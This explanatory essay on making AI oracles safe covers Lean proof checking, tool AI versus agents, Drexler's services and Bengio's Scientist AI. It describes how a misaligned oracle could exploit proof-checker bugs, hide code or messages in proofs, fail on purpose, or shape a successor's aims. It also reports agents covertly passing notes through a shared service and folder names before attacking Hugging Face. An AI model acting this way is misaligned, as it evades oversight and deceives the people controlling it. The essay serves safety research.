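Suppose an oracle proves that a new training method reaches the same accuracy with half the data. The theorem is true and contains no recommendation, but a laboratory with competitors will use the method. Its next system will be able to learn more from the same data, and it may also acquire different aims than the old method would have produced. The theorem does not cover aims, so the laboratory would have to study the new system to discover this side effect.

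A misaligned oracle might choose a training method because it would produce a successor that shared the oracle's aims. The oracle would stay in its box while people built the successor and gave it the tools and network access they had denied the oracle. The oracle would have to predict how the training method shapes aims, which nobody can do reliably now. But a superintelligence might learn to, and its readers would have no independent way to make the same prediction.

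Forbidding results about machine learning is an obvious precaution, but such a rule is hard to define because much of the field's theory is statistics, linear algebra and optimisation. A theorem about finding the lowest point of a curved surface may help with training neural networks as well as scheduling trains. A rule that excluded every result useful for machine learning would exclude much of applied mathematics. AI laboratories that adopted it would also give up the theory they most want.

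### How a proof assistant checks a proof

A proof assistant is a program that checks whether a proof follows the rules of logic. In Lean, one such program, a statement is a specification, called a type, and a proof is an object that meets it. An example of a statement is that the sum of two even numbers is even, where a number is even if it is twice some whole number.

1. A proof that *a* is even consists of a whole number *k* and a demonstration that *a* = 2*k*.
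2. A proof that *b* is even consists of a whole number *m* and a demonstration that *b* = 2*m*.
3. To prove the claim, somebody writes a procedure that takes these two proofs and produces a proof that *a* + *b* is even. The procedure supplies the number *k* + *m* and the calculation 2*k* + 2*m* = 2(*k* + *m*).
4. Lean confirms that the procedure produces an object of the required type for every *a* and *b*.

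Lean checks a proof in two stages, as Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* describes. A large program translates what the author wrote, shortcuts included, into a minimal formal language. A small program called the kernel then checks the translation step by step. If the large program makes a mistake, the kernel should reject the result, so people mainly have to trust the kernel. Xataka compares the kernel to an auditor who can tell whether a firm's accounts balance without understanding its business.

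Machine checking is a great advantage when a proof's author is untrustworthy. In the persuasion experiments, people could hardly tell true claims from false ones, but flattery and invented identities have no effect on a proof checker's kernel. It also doesn't matter how hard the proof was to find. Anthropic reported that its model Claude took eleven days to write a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and that people wrote only the one-line statement of the goal.

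In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that implies tight limits on how irregularly the prime numbers can occur. He released 17 million lines of Lean code instead of a conventional paper, so mathematicians had to check a proof that nobody could read. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day later, after volunteers had made four checks.

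They first confirmed that the formal statement was the Riemann hypothesis. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts had examined it before the proof existed. Dozens of people then compiled Alpöge's code and obtained the same file. Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem he had proved was identical to Mathlib's statement. Finally, several kernels written in different programming languages accepted the proof. Two of these kernels have been formally proved, assuming standard set theory, never to accept a false proof.

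The volunteers ran these last checks on an exported copy containing only the proof. Lean files can include code that runs on the reader's computer, and the export kept any malicious code away from the checkers. An oracle's operators would need the same precaution, since the oracle could otherwise escape its box by hiding code in a proof file.

Proof-checking programs can have bugs. In September 2026, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* showed how a bug in Lean could make a bogus proof a few lines long appear to have been checked. Lean's developers have fixed it. People writing honest proofs might never have encountered such a bug, but a system that gained from passing the check would have reason to look for one. Checking a proof with several independent kernels helps because a bug in one is unlikely to be present in another, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians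 must rely on machines to check new results* explains. A superintelligence might find a different bug in each, but getting a bogus proof past the two checkers with proofs of correctness would be much harder.

### Making other mathematical tools reliable

Sarma and Hay (2017), in *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, proposed extending this kind of rigour to computer algebra systems, which scientists use to solve equations and simplify formulas. They regarded these systems as primitive oracles for mathematics. A superintelligent oracle might use one as a component, and a flaw in it could help the oracle deceive its users with answers that are hard to verify.

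Such flaws exist because computer algebra systems are large collections of methods that do not always fit together. One standard result is

∫ *x*ⁿ d*x* = *x*ⁿ⁺¹/(*n* + 1),

apart from a constant. This fails when *n* is −1, because it then requires dividing by zero, and the correct answer is the logarithm of *x*. A system that works out the general formula first and substitutes −1 afterwards gets nonsense. A person would notice this in one line of algebra but probably not in the middle of a calculation with a million steps.

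Sarma and Hay described several ways to combine computer algebra with proof assistants. Some link two existing programs so that they can solve problems neither could solve alone. For example, to prove that *n*⁵ ≤ 5ⁿ for every whole number from 5 upwards, a proof assistant can organise the argument from each number to the next while the algebra system expands (*n* + 1)⁵. But the combined proof is only as reliable as the algebra system. The safest approach is to build the algebra system inside the proof assistant, which then has to prove every simplification correct.

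The drawback in 2017 was the labour of rebuilding programs that had taken many hundreds of person-years to write. Sarma and Hay also suggested less laborious measures, such as marking each step that relied on computer algebra and attaching a rough level of confidence, and they recommended developing proof checkers for the combined systems. Since Claude can now write millions of lines of Lean, labour is probably a much smaller obstacle. Reliable tools would give a misaligned oracle fewer flaws to exploit, but it could still choose which true results to report.

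### What a checked proof leaves open

A successful check guarantees that the formal statement follows from the axioms, which are the formal system's starting assumptions. People still have to decide whether the statement means what they think it does. Suppose an oracle proves that every vaccination plan meeting twelve conditions will stop an outbreak. If the conditions contradict one another, no plan can meet them all, so the theorem is true but useless. An official who skimmed the conditions might still think it supported the ministry's plan.

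Even a correct statement about equations may not describe the world. OpenAI proved that the speed of a fluid can grow without limit in the Navier–Stokes equations, but real water cannot move infinitely fast, so the result shows where the equations stop describing real water. The proof also relies on an outside force, so a reader told only that AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem might wrongly assume that the proof covered a fluid with no outside force acting on it.

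People can check what a statement means without understanding its proof. In October 2026 OpenAI said that a model had proved the mathematical existence of Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. A committee of five physicists compared the Lean statement with the original problem and declared themselves satisfied on 10 November. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that they did not claim to "fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof. They could make this comparison because experts had already described the problem. If a superintelligence invented the concepts in its own theorem, people would have to learn them from the system whose work they were checking.

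The explanation that accompanies a checked proof can also be wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared OpenAI's written Navier–Stokes proof with the Lean code. At one point the written proof claims a bound that uses four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest result in the code needs five and so proves less. Elsewhere the code proves a different bound with a different argument. The code still supports the theorem, and the three researchers do not claim that the written proof is wrong. OpenAI answered that its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

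They also gave GPT-6 Astra a deliberately bad proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. It wrongly factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which gives −1 instead of 1 at *x* = 0. They asked Astra to write the argument in Lean, and it returned a valid proof that used the correct factors. Anyone who took the successful check as evidence for the original argument would have been misled. The theorem was true, but readers of an oracle's papers would want to reuse its intermediate results, which might not have been checked.

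Checking a proof also doesn't show why the oracle proved one theorem and not another. People can limit its choice by setting the problems themselves, as OpenAI did, but the oracle could still fail deliberately, much as it could answer "undetermined" to a question it could settle. Publishing the prompts would at least let outsiders see what people had asked for. The group that advised OpenAI had urged AI companies to disclose their prompts, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*, but OpenAI did not publish the prompts for its manuscripts.

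The oracle can also choose which proof to give, because a theorem may have many valid proofs. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* puts Alpöge's files at roughly 239 million bytes, or 1.9 billion bits, whereas a yes-or-no answer takes one bit. Operators worried about hidden messages could have the kernel check the proof, then publish only the verdict and delete the proof. They would then know that the theorem was true but not why, and mathematicians often find the methods in a proof more useful than the theorem.

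A true and well-understood theorem can have harmful applications. A proof checker checks only the logic, so it would accept a correct proof about breaking encryption just as it would accept one about prime numbers.

### Safety and usefulness

Defenders of these restrictions can reply, largely correctly, that a system limited to checked mathematics would still be far safer than a general adviser. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would have no immediate practical applications, and it is hard to see how it could ruin a country. The oracle's persuasiveness also matters much less if people accept a claim only after a kernel has checked it, and growing reliance on the oracle is less dangerous if they never stop checking. The main remaining dangers come from results people can apply quickly, especially in cryptography and machine learning, and from unchecked explanations. Operators could reduce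 both by choosing the problems themselves and publishing very little besides checked statements.

The requirement for verification provides most of this safety, but it also has the greatest drawbacks. The table applies each restriction separately to some questions people might want to ask.

| Question | Mathematics and physics only | No recommendations | Only answers that a program can verify |
|---|---|---|---|
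| Is the Riemann hypothesis true? | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Can this program ever enter a forbidden state? | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| How much uranium-235 does a bomb need? | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Which of sixteen vaccines prevents the most deaths? | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Which vaccine should the ministry order? | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

Both weaker restrictions would allow the question about uranium. A program could check the calculation, but the answer also depends on how uranium nuclei behave, which physicists have to measure. The answer to nearly every question about the physical world depends on measurement in this way, so people who insisted on checkable proofs would have to stop asking a superintelligence which drugs work, what causes a disease, how the climate will change or whether a war is likely. They could ask it to prove theorems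 about a model of an epidemic, but they would have to judge for themselves whether the model was accurate.

People using an oracle restricted to checkable proofs could not ask it for most kinds of help with controlling AI. Nobody has formally defined misalignment, so the oracle could not prove that a new system was free of it. It might prove narrower claims, such as that the software confining an AI never opens a network connection, if people could specify exactly what that software and the hardware under it do. Engineers already use proof assistants this way for software and computer chips whose failure would have serious consequences. A health ministry could ask for a proof that the program controlling its vaccine refrigerators never sets a temperature outside the permitted range, but it would need to determine the right range by other means.

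## Systems designed to answer without pursuing goals

Restricting an oracle to checkable proofs limits what a misaligned one can do, but rules out most practical questions. Some researchers therefore propose building an adviser without goals, which could answer questions on any subject. The only remaining risks would be its mistakes and what people did with its answers.

### Tool AI

In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a critique of the Singularity Institute, the research group Yudkowsky had helped found. He thought the group had overlooked tool AI. His example was Google Maps, which suggests routes that drivers are free to ignore.

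Karnofsky argued that a far more capable program could work the same way. If a ministry asked how to produce the most vaccine, the program would calculate the best action, then show that action, its other likely effects and some good alternatives. An agent would make the same calculation and then carry out the action. Developers could leave out that last step, as they already do in most software.

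Yudkowsky replied a month later that the danger begins when a program searches for the best plan. A map program only chooses among routes, and a driver can see nearly everything that matters about a route on a small screen. A program looking for the best way to end an outbreak would search through plans of every kind, and the plan it ranked highest could have side effects that nobody noticed. It would also need a good model of what people care about to choose which effects to display.

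This reply shows that a tool's plans can be dangerous, but not that a tool is as dangerous as an agent. A tool might produce a plan with hidden harms by chance, but unlike a misaligned agent, it would not be looking for one.

Yudkowsky had also argued, in an earlier essay, *Dreams of Friendliness*, that every oracle must be something like an agent. LessWrong's *Oracle AI* summarises the reasoning. An intelligent system could believe many things, only a few of them correct, so it needs a process for selecting the correct ones. That process has the goal of correct beliefs, which more computing power would help it achieve. The oracle might therefore work out that it could answer a question better if it turned all the matter outside its box into a computer, which would kill everyone.

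An oracle has to select correct answers from many wrong ones, but it does not follow that it would seek more computing power to do so. A pocket calculator also selects the right sum from endless wrong ones, and it never tries to get a bigger battery because its procedure only covers sums. An oracle would seek computing power only if it also ranked actions in the world by how accurate they would make it. Whether training would produce such a system is a separate question.

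*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, accepts that a system could in theory be highly intelligent without being an agent. But it counts a question-answering system as an agent whose actions are text if the world it operates in persists from one question to the next. Such a system has fewer ways to act than a robot and less control over the results, but its answers today affect the questions people ask tomorrow. If its goal is to minimise its future prediction errors, it benefits from making the world more predictable and getting its users to ask easier questions.

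Genewein and colleagues also mention "myopic" designs, which pursue only immediate rewards and so gain nothing if later questions are easier. They think such designs might at least partly avoid the drive to acquire resources and resist shutdown.

### Pressure to turn tools into agents

Even if a safe tool is possible, people may turn it into an agent. The essayist Gwern Branwen argued this in 2016 in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, partly because agents can act faster. A trading program that waits for a person to approve each trade will lose money to one that doesn't wait, so its owner will be tempted to let it trade without approval.

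His other reason is that agents can become more intelligent than tools. A system learns faster if it can choose which data to study and which experiments to run, and it solves harder problems if it can decide which lines of reasoning should get more computing time. These choices are all actions, and a developer who forbade them would get an adviser that gave worse advice and was also slower to act on it.

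Branwen's prediction about what people would build has held up so far, since developers soon turned chatbots into agents. Genewein and colleagues also expect the most influential systems to be fully autonomous, because human supervision is slow and expensive. But the pressure to remove supervision depends on the task, and is weaker for a ministry planning hospitals than for a company defending its network against a fast attack.

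Branwen's argument about intelligence is harder to avoid because it also applies to people who are willing to wait. But a system can choose its next calculation without choosing what its readers do. A chess program, for example, selects which positions to examine more deeply but does not search for ways to distract its opponent. Nobody knows whether a much more general system would keep these two kinds of choice separate.

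Drexler proposed in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that people could get superintelligent abilities from many separate services, each with a limited task, budget and amount of time, instead of building one general agent. A ministry might have one service design a vaccine, another look for side effects and a third plan deliveries, while others developed and tested new services. Together they could do whatever a superintelligent agent could, though none would need long-term aims. A translation service, for instance, can be excellent without having any goal for what happens after the reader gets the text.

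Services with limited tasks are easier to test than a general adviser, and people can use one to check another. But somebody has to connect them, and customers would probably pay for an agent to do it rather than manage many services themselves. Giving systems limited tasks also doesn't guarantee that they will stay separate. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe what happened before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. Each agent was supposed to work alone on a cybersecurity challenge, but in May agents found that they could leave notes for one another in a shared service for installing software. When OpenAI rebuilt the service, which erased the notes, the agents started writing messages in the names of folders. About 1,200 agents eventually exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

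Those agents were trained to pursue results, so they are weak evidence about services designed not to. But they do show that dividing work among many systems is not enough if each system will look for any way to finish its part.

### How Scientist AI would work

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed Scientist AI in 2025. It is the most detailed current proposal for an adviser with no aims. Its central part, the Predictor, answers questions with probabilities. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) gives the mathematical argument for Scientist AI's safety.

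Bengio and colleagues think ordinary training gives language models unintended goals in two ways. The models first learn to imitate human writing, and may pick up human drives such as self-preservation. Developers then reward answers that people approve of, which encourages the models to seek approval. Their design is meant to avoid both problems.

**Separating facts from reports.** Before training, a program sorts the data into facts and reports of what somebody said. Only direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements count as facts. Everything else is recorded as a report, with its source and date. If a company claims on its website that its vaccine keeps for a year, the training data will state that the company said so on a certain day. The Predictor has to estimate whether the claim is true.

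Suppose the Predictor starts with a 50% probability that the vaccine keeps for a year. The company wants to sell vaccines, so it would make the claim 95% of the time if it were true and 60% of the time if it were false. Its statement therefore raises the probability only to 61%. An independent laboratory then confirms the claim. The laboratory would confirm a true claim 90% of the time and a false one 10% of the time, so the probability rises to 93%. A model trained to imitate these documents might simply have repeated that the vaccine keeps for a year.

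**Estimating probabilities from fixed data.** Developers fix the data, D, before training begins. They also choose a prior, the probabilities that the system would assign before seeing any data, which favours simpler explanations of the world. For a question *y* in a context *x*, the ideal answer is

P(*y* given *x* and D),

the probability that follows from the prior and the data. This ideal, called the Bayesian posterior, can be mistaken if the data are poor, but it has no preference about what happens next. Nobody can calculate it exactly for questions about the real world, so developers train a neural network to approximate it.

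The Predictor can answer at once or with the help of an Explainer, a second trained component that proposes statements that might be relevant to the question. For the vaccine, the Explainer might propose that an ingredient breaks down in warm weather. The Predictor estimates how likely that is and how much it would matter, then averages over several explanations. People can read the statements to see how the Predictor reached its answer.

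The Predictor may learn to forecast what its own answers would cause, but training must never favour one version because of what its answers cause. For example, developers could not release several versions and keep the one whose forecasts came true most often, since that could favour a version that influences events to make its forecasts come true. They may still record what happened after a release and use it as ordinary data to train a later Predictor.

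The paper calls the mathematical form of this rule consequence-invariance. Roughly, training must treat two possible futures alike if the prior cannot distinguish them. In one of the paper's examples, a number starts at 0 and moves up or down by 1 at each step. If the Predictor announces any chance of a rise between 25% and 75%, that becomes the true chance. The Predictor could therefore steer the number to +5 by forecasting a likely rise whenever the number was below 5 and a likely fall whenever it was above 5, and every forecast would be correct.

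Nothing in the example distinguishes upward from downward except the label. Let *b*(*z*) be the forecast chance of a rise from position *z*, minus one half. A consequence-invariant Predictor must then satisfy

*b*(−*z*) = −*b*(*z*).

Under the rule, a Predictor that pushes the number up at −3 must push it down equally hard at 3. This excludes a Predictor steering towards +5, which would push upward at both. But the rule would allow a Predictor steering towards 0, which would push up at −3 and down at 3. The protection depends on the outcome having a mirror image that is indistinguishable from it under the prior. Many outcomes that matter to people, such as whether a war starts, have no obvious mirror image, and Bengio and colleagues leave open how much protection the rule would give there.

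**Withholding harmful answers.** Separate code, called the scaffold, decides whether to release each answer. Its designers first specify a harmful event H, and the scaffold asks the Predictor how likely H is if it releases the answer and if it says nothing. It then calculates

logit P(H if released) − logit P(H if withheld),

where logit *p* is the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). If the result reaches a threshold, the scaffold withholds the answer. With a threshold of 0.5, it would withhold an answer that raised the chance of harm from 1% to 2%, a difference of 0.70. It would release one that raised the chance from 50% to 51%, a difference of 0.04, even though both add one percentage point.

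The scaffold does pursue the goal of avoiding H. Unlike a goal hidden in a neural network, this one is written in code that people can read and change.

### The bound on dangerous Predictors

The guardrail relies on the Predictor's own estimates of harm, so it fails if the Predictor underestimates harm in the wrong places. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if its use behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of H, over the whole period of use, by more than a limit chosen by the designers. They measure this increase by the ideal probabilities, not by the Predictor's own. Their main theorem states that at every stage of training,

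P(the Predictor is dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

Training starts from random settings, and each possible setting gives a different Predictor. If these untrained Predictors are sorted into narrow bands by how far their answers are from the ideal, R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any one band.

C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply the share of dangerous Predictors within a band. If one Predictor in a billion is dangerous in the worst band and C_bad is a thousand, the chance that training produces a dangerous one is at most one in a million.

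The proof takes only a few lines. After training, the dangerous share of every band is at most C_bad × R_shell, so the share over all the bands can't be higher. Nearly all the difficulty lies in showing that the two factors are small. The paper argues that they are but doesn't measure or calculate either one, and according to the paper, neither can be computed directly in practice. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a press release from the non-profit organisation developing the design, calls the chance of a dangerous system "extremely small" under stated conditions.

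#### Why dangerous Predictors might be rare

Bengio and colleagues expect R_shell to be small because serious harm would usually require many errors that fit together. They imagine a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that could seriously harm 100 users, but only if the guardrail wrongly approved 100 critical messages to each of them. If a random Predictor had a 1% chance of making each error, independently of the rest, the chance of making all 10,000 would be

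0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

The paper presents this as an illustration, and its theorem does not assume that errors are independent. But a neural network's errors often share a cause. A Predictor that misjudged how flattery affects lonely people might approve all 10,000 messages because of that one mistake. If 1% of Predictors made the mistake, the dangerous share would be 1%.

An appendix gives a geometrical version of the argument, in which a Predictor's errors form an arrow in a space with one dimension for each question it could face. If the arrow points in a random direction, very little of it lies in the few dimensions that matter for a particular harm. If 1,000 of a million dimensions matter, they contain on average 0.1% of the arrow's squared length. By the paper's formula, the chance that they contain at least 1% is below 10⁻³⁰⁰⁰.

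Trained networks do not make errors in random directions, and the appendix acknowledges that this estimate can fail if harmful errors hardly affect the training score. The design therefore requires enough training questions about harm that errors on them noticeably affect the score. This should help with harms that developers think to ask about.

#### Why training might not favour them

The argument that C_bad is small relies on consequence-invariance. Since nothing in training rewards a Predictor for causing H, training could favour dangerous Predictors only by accident, for example if they were easier to reach from the usual starting points. Bengio and colleagues suggest comparing Predictors with similar errors to check whether anything visible during training, such as how steeply the error changes, predicts which ones are dangerous. If something does, C_bad might be large.

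Researchers could also test the claim that R_shell is small by deliberately searching for dangerous Predictors within a narrow band. Finding many would be strong evidence against the claim, but finding none would be much weaker evidence for it, because the search might have missed them.

The paper also gives a simpler result that does not need C_bad. With enough computation, the Predictor's probabilities approach the ideal ones, so its guarded answers become as safe as the ideal's would be. But this result and the claim that fully trained Predictors are safe assume that the ideal's answers would be safe in combination. Suppose each answer adds only 0.05 to the log-odds of a disaster that starts with a probability of 0.1%. The guardrail would release every answer, but if the effects added up, a hundred answers would raise the probability to about 13%. Designers could set a limit on total risk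 and divide it among the answers if they knew how the risks combined.

### What the guarantee excludes

The theorem covers only harm from the Predictor's own misalignment. Bengio and colleagues list several kinds of harm that it does not cover.

- Honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power.
- Hazards that the data do not reveal, since the theorem measures danger by the ideal probabilities and not by what would actually happen.
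- Deliberate misuse by people who have an honest Predictor.
- Agents that people build around the Predictor.
- Data or priors that somebody has manipulated, questions designed to trick the system, and several Predictors influencing one another.

An honest Predictor trained on everything chemists knew in 1930 might have given CFCs a very low probability of damaging the atmosphere. That might have been the best answer the evidence allowed. A superintelligence could infer more from the same evidence, so it would probably miss fewer such hazards than people do, but it could still miss some.

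Excluding misuse is also a large concession, because whoever runs the scaffold chooses H and the threshold. An army could define H as harm to its own side and use the Predictor to compare attacks on its enemy. The design also rests on the assumption that withholding an answer is the cautious choice. That suits a question about a new weapon, but people may die if the guardrail withholds the name of a vaccine during an outbreak.

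Someone could easily build an agent around the Predictor. A short program could list a thousand possible actions, ask the Predictor how likely each is to achieve some goal, and carry out the one with the highest probability. The Predictor would remain honest and have no aims, while the program used its superhuman forecasts to pursue the goal. Branwen expects users to make this change, and the paper's guarantees do not prevent it, according to its abstract.

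LawZero intends the Predictor to work alongside agents as a check on them. Lu and Bengio give the example of an agent that proposes a software patch. The Predictor estimates how likely the patch is to repair the fault, interrupt an essential service or introduce a new weakness, and the guardrail permits the patch only if the risks are low enough.

This arrangement also gives people designs, which the Predictor alone would not provide because it answers with probabilities. But an agent that kept trying patches until one passed would in effect be searching for the Predictor's errors, so it would help little that those errors are rare among all possible questions. Lu and Bengio recommend independent checks, ordinary software controls and human approval for important actions.

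### Objections to Scientist AI

#### Goals that arise during training

A system can end up with goals even if its developers leave them out of the training objective. A network trained to predict people must represent how people plan and deceive, and it might develop its own planning process that pursues some aim. Researchers call such a process an inner optimiser.

Bengio and colleagues reply that the theorem doesn't depend on where the errors come from. An inner optimiser could do serious harm only by distorting many estimates of harm in a coordinated way. Predictors that do this should be rare among those with similar errors, and training gives them no advantage. The Predictor also keeps no memory between questions, which makes it harder to carry out a plan over several answers.

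This reply is weaker than it looks, because a single inner optimiser could coordinate thousands of errors. The likelihood of such coordination depends on how often networks contain an inner optimiser, not on how many errors it would have to make. The optimiser might not need memory either, since copies with the same aim could coordinate by predicting one another's answers. The reply's stronger point is that training a predictor never rewards pursuing such an aim, whereas training an agent to get results does. An inner optimiser would have to appear because it helped with prediction, then distort some predictions without losing too much accuracy.

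People might also detect it through the Explainer, since its statements are in ordinary language and must improve the Predictor's accuracy. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a network could contain knowledge that never appears in such statements, so they have only partly solved the problem of getting a system to report the knowledge it contains.

#### Reporting opinion as fact

Outside mathematics and science, nearly all the data would be reports of what people said. The Predictor might therefore learn to answer "Is this true?" with what people would say, like the imitator of human graders described by Friedl and colleagues. To prevent this, the design requires the Explainer to consider whether a claim is true whenever it explains why somebody made it. This trains the Predictor to estimate truth in every subject people discuss.

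Bengio and colleagues also expect truth to be the simplest explanation for much of what people say. For example, thousands of travellers agree about where a city is because they have the location right. The argument works less well when people share a mistake, as the chemists of 1930 did. If many people learned a claim from the same textbook, that explains their agreement equally well whether the claim is true or false. Bengio and colleagues treat the assumption as something developers would have to test in a working system.

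#### Predictions that affect their own outcome

A Predictor without aims still has to answer the startup founder, whose chance of success could become 10%, 80% or 90% depending on the answer it announces. In this design, the Predictor estimates what would follow from each possible announcement, but training never rewards it for what actually follows. The scaffold then chooses among the self-consistent answers by a published rule, such as preferring the one least likely to lead to H. If no answer is self-consistent, the scaffold looks for one that is close to self-consistent.

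People can inspect this rule in advance, as they can the rules Heitzig proposes, but it still affects the founder's prospects. Heitzig suggests combining the two designs, so that the guardrail would use a set of probabilities of harm and judge an answer by the highest.

### Progress by late 2026

Bengio launched LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to develop Scientist AI. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* reported that LawZero had $30 million and more than a dozen researchers. LawZero planned to demonstrate the method with open-source models, then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at the scale of the leading systems.

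Governments have since provided some of that money. According to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, the organisation will use the C$300 million to hire researchers, open an office in Berlin and secure its own computing power in Canada.

LawZero does not appear to have published tests of a trained Predictor by late 2026. The 2026 paper specifies what the program that separates facts from reports must achieve, but it gives no finished method and leaves experiments to future work. Lu and Bengio's September article still describes the design in terms of its requirements. In November, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* described researchers as still building the system.

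Researchers could begin testing parts of the design before anyone builds a full Predictor. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking about the same claim as a fact and as something someone said, to see whether the system distinguishes the two, and checking that its answers stay the same when researchers rephrase or translate the question. Under the full design, developers would train a Predictor from scratch, because an existing language model may already have absorbed human drives. But they could also train an existing model further with the new method and measure whether it became more honest.

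Success with a small model would not show that the method works for a superintelligence. Bengio said at the launch that a guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors, so LawZero's Predictor would have to be as capable as the leading laboratories' systems before it could supervise them.
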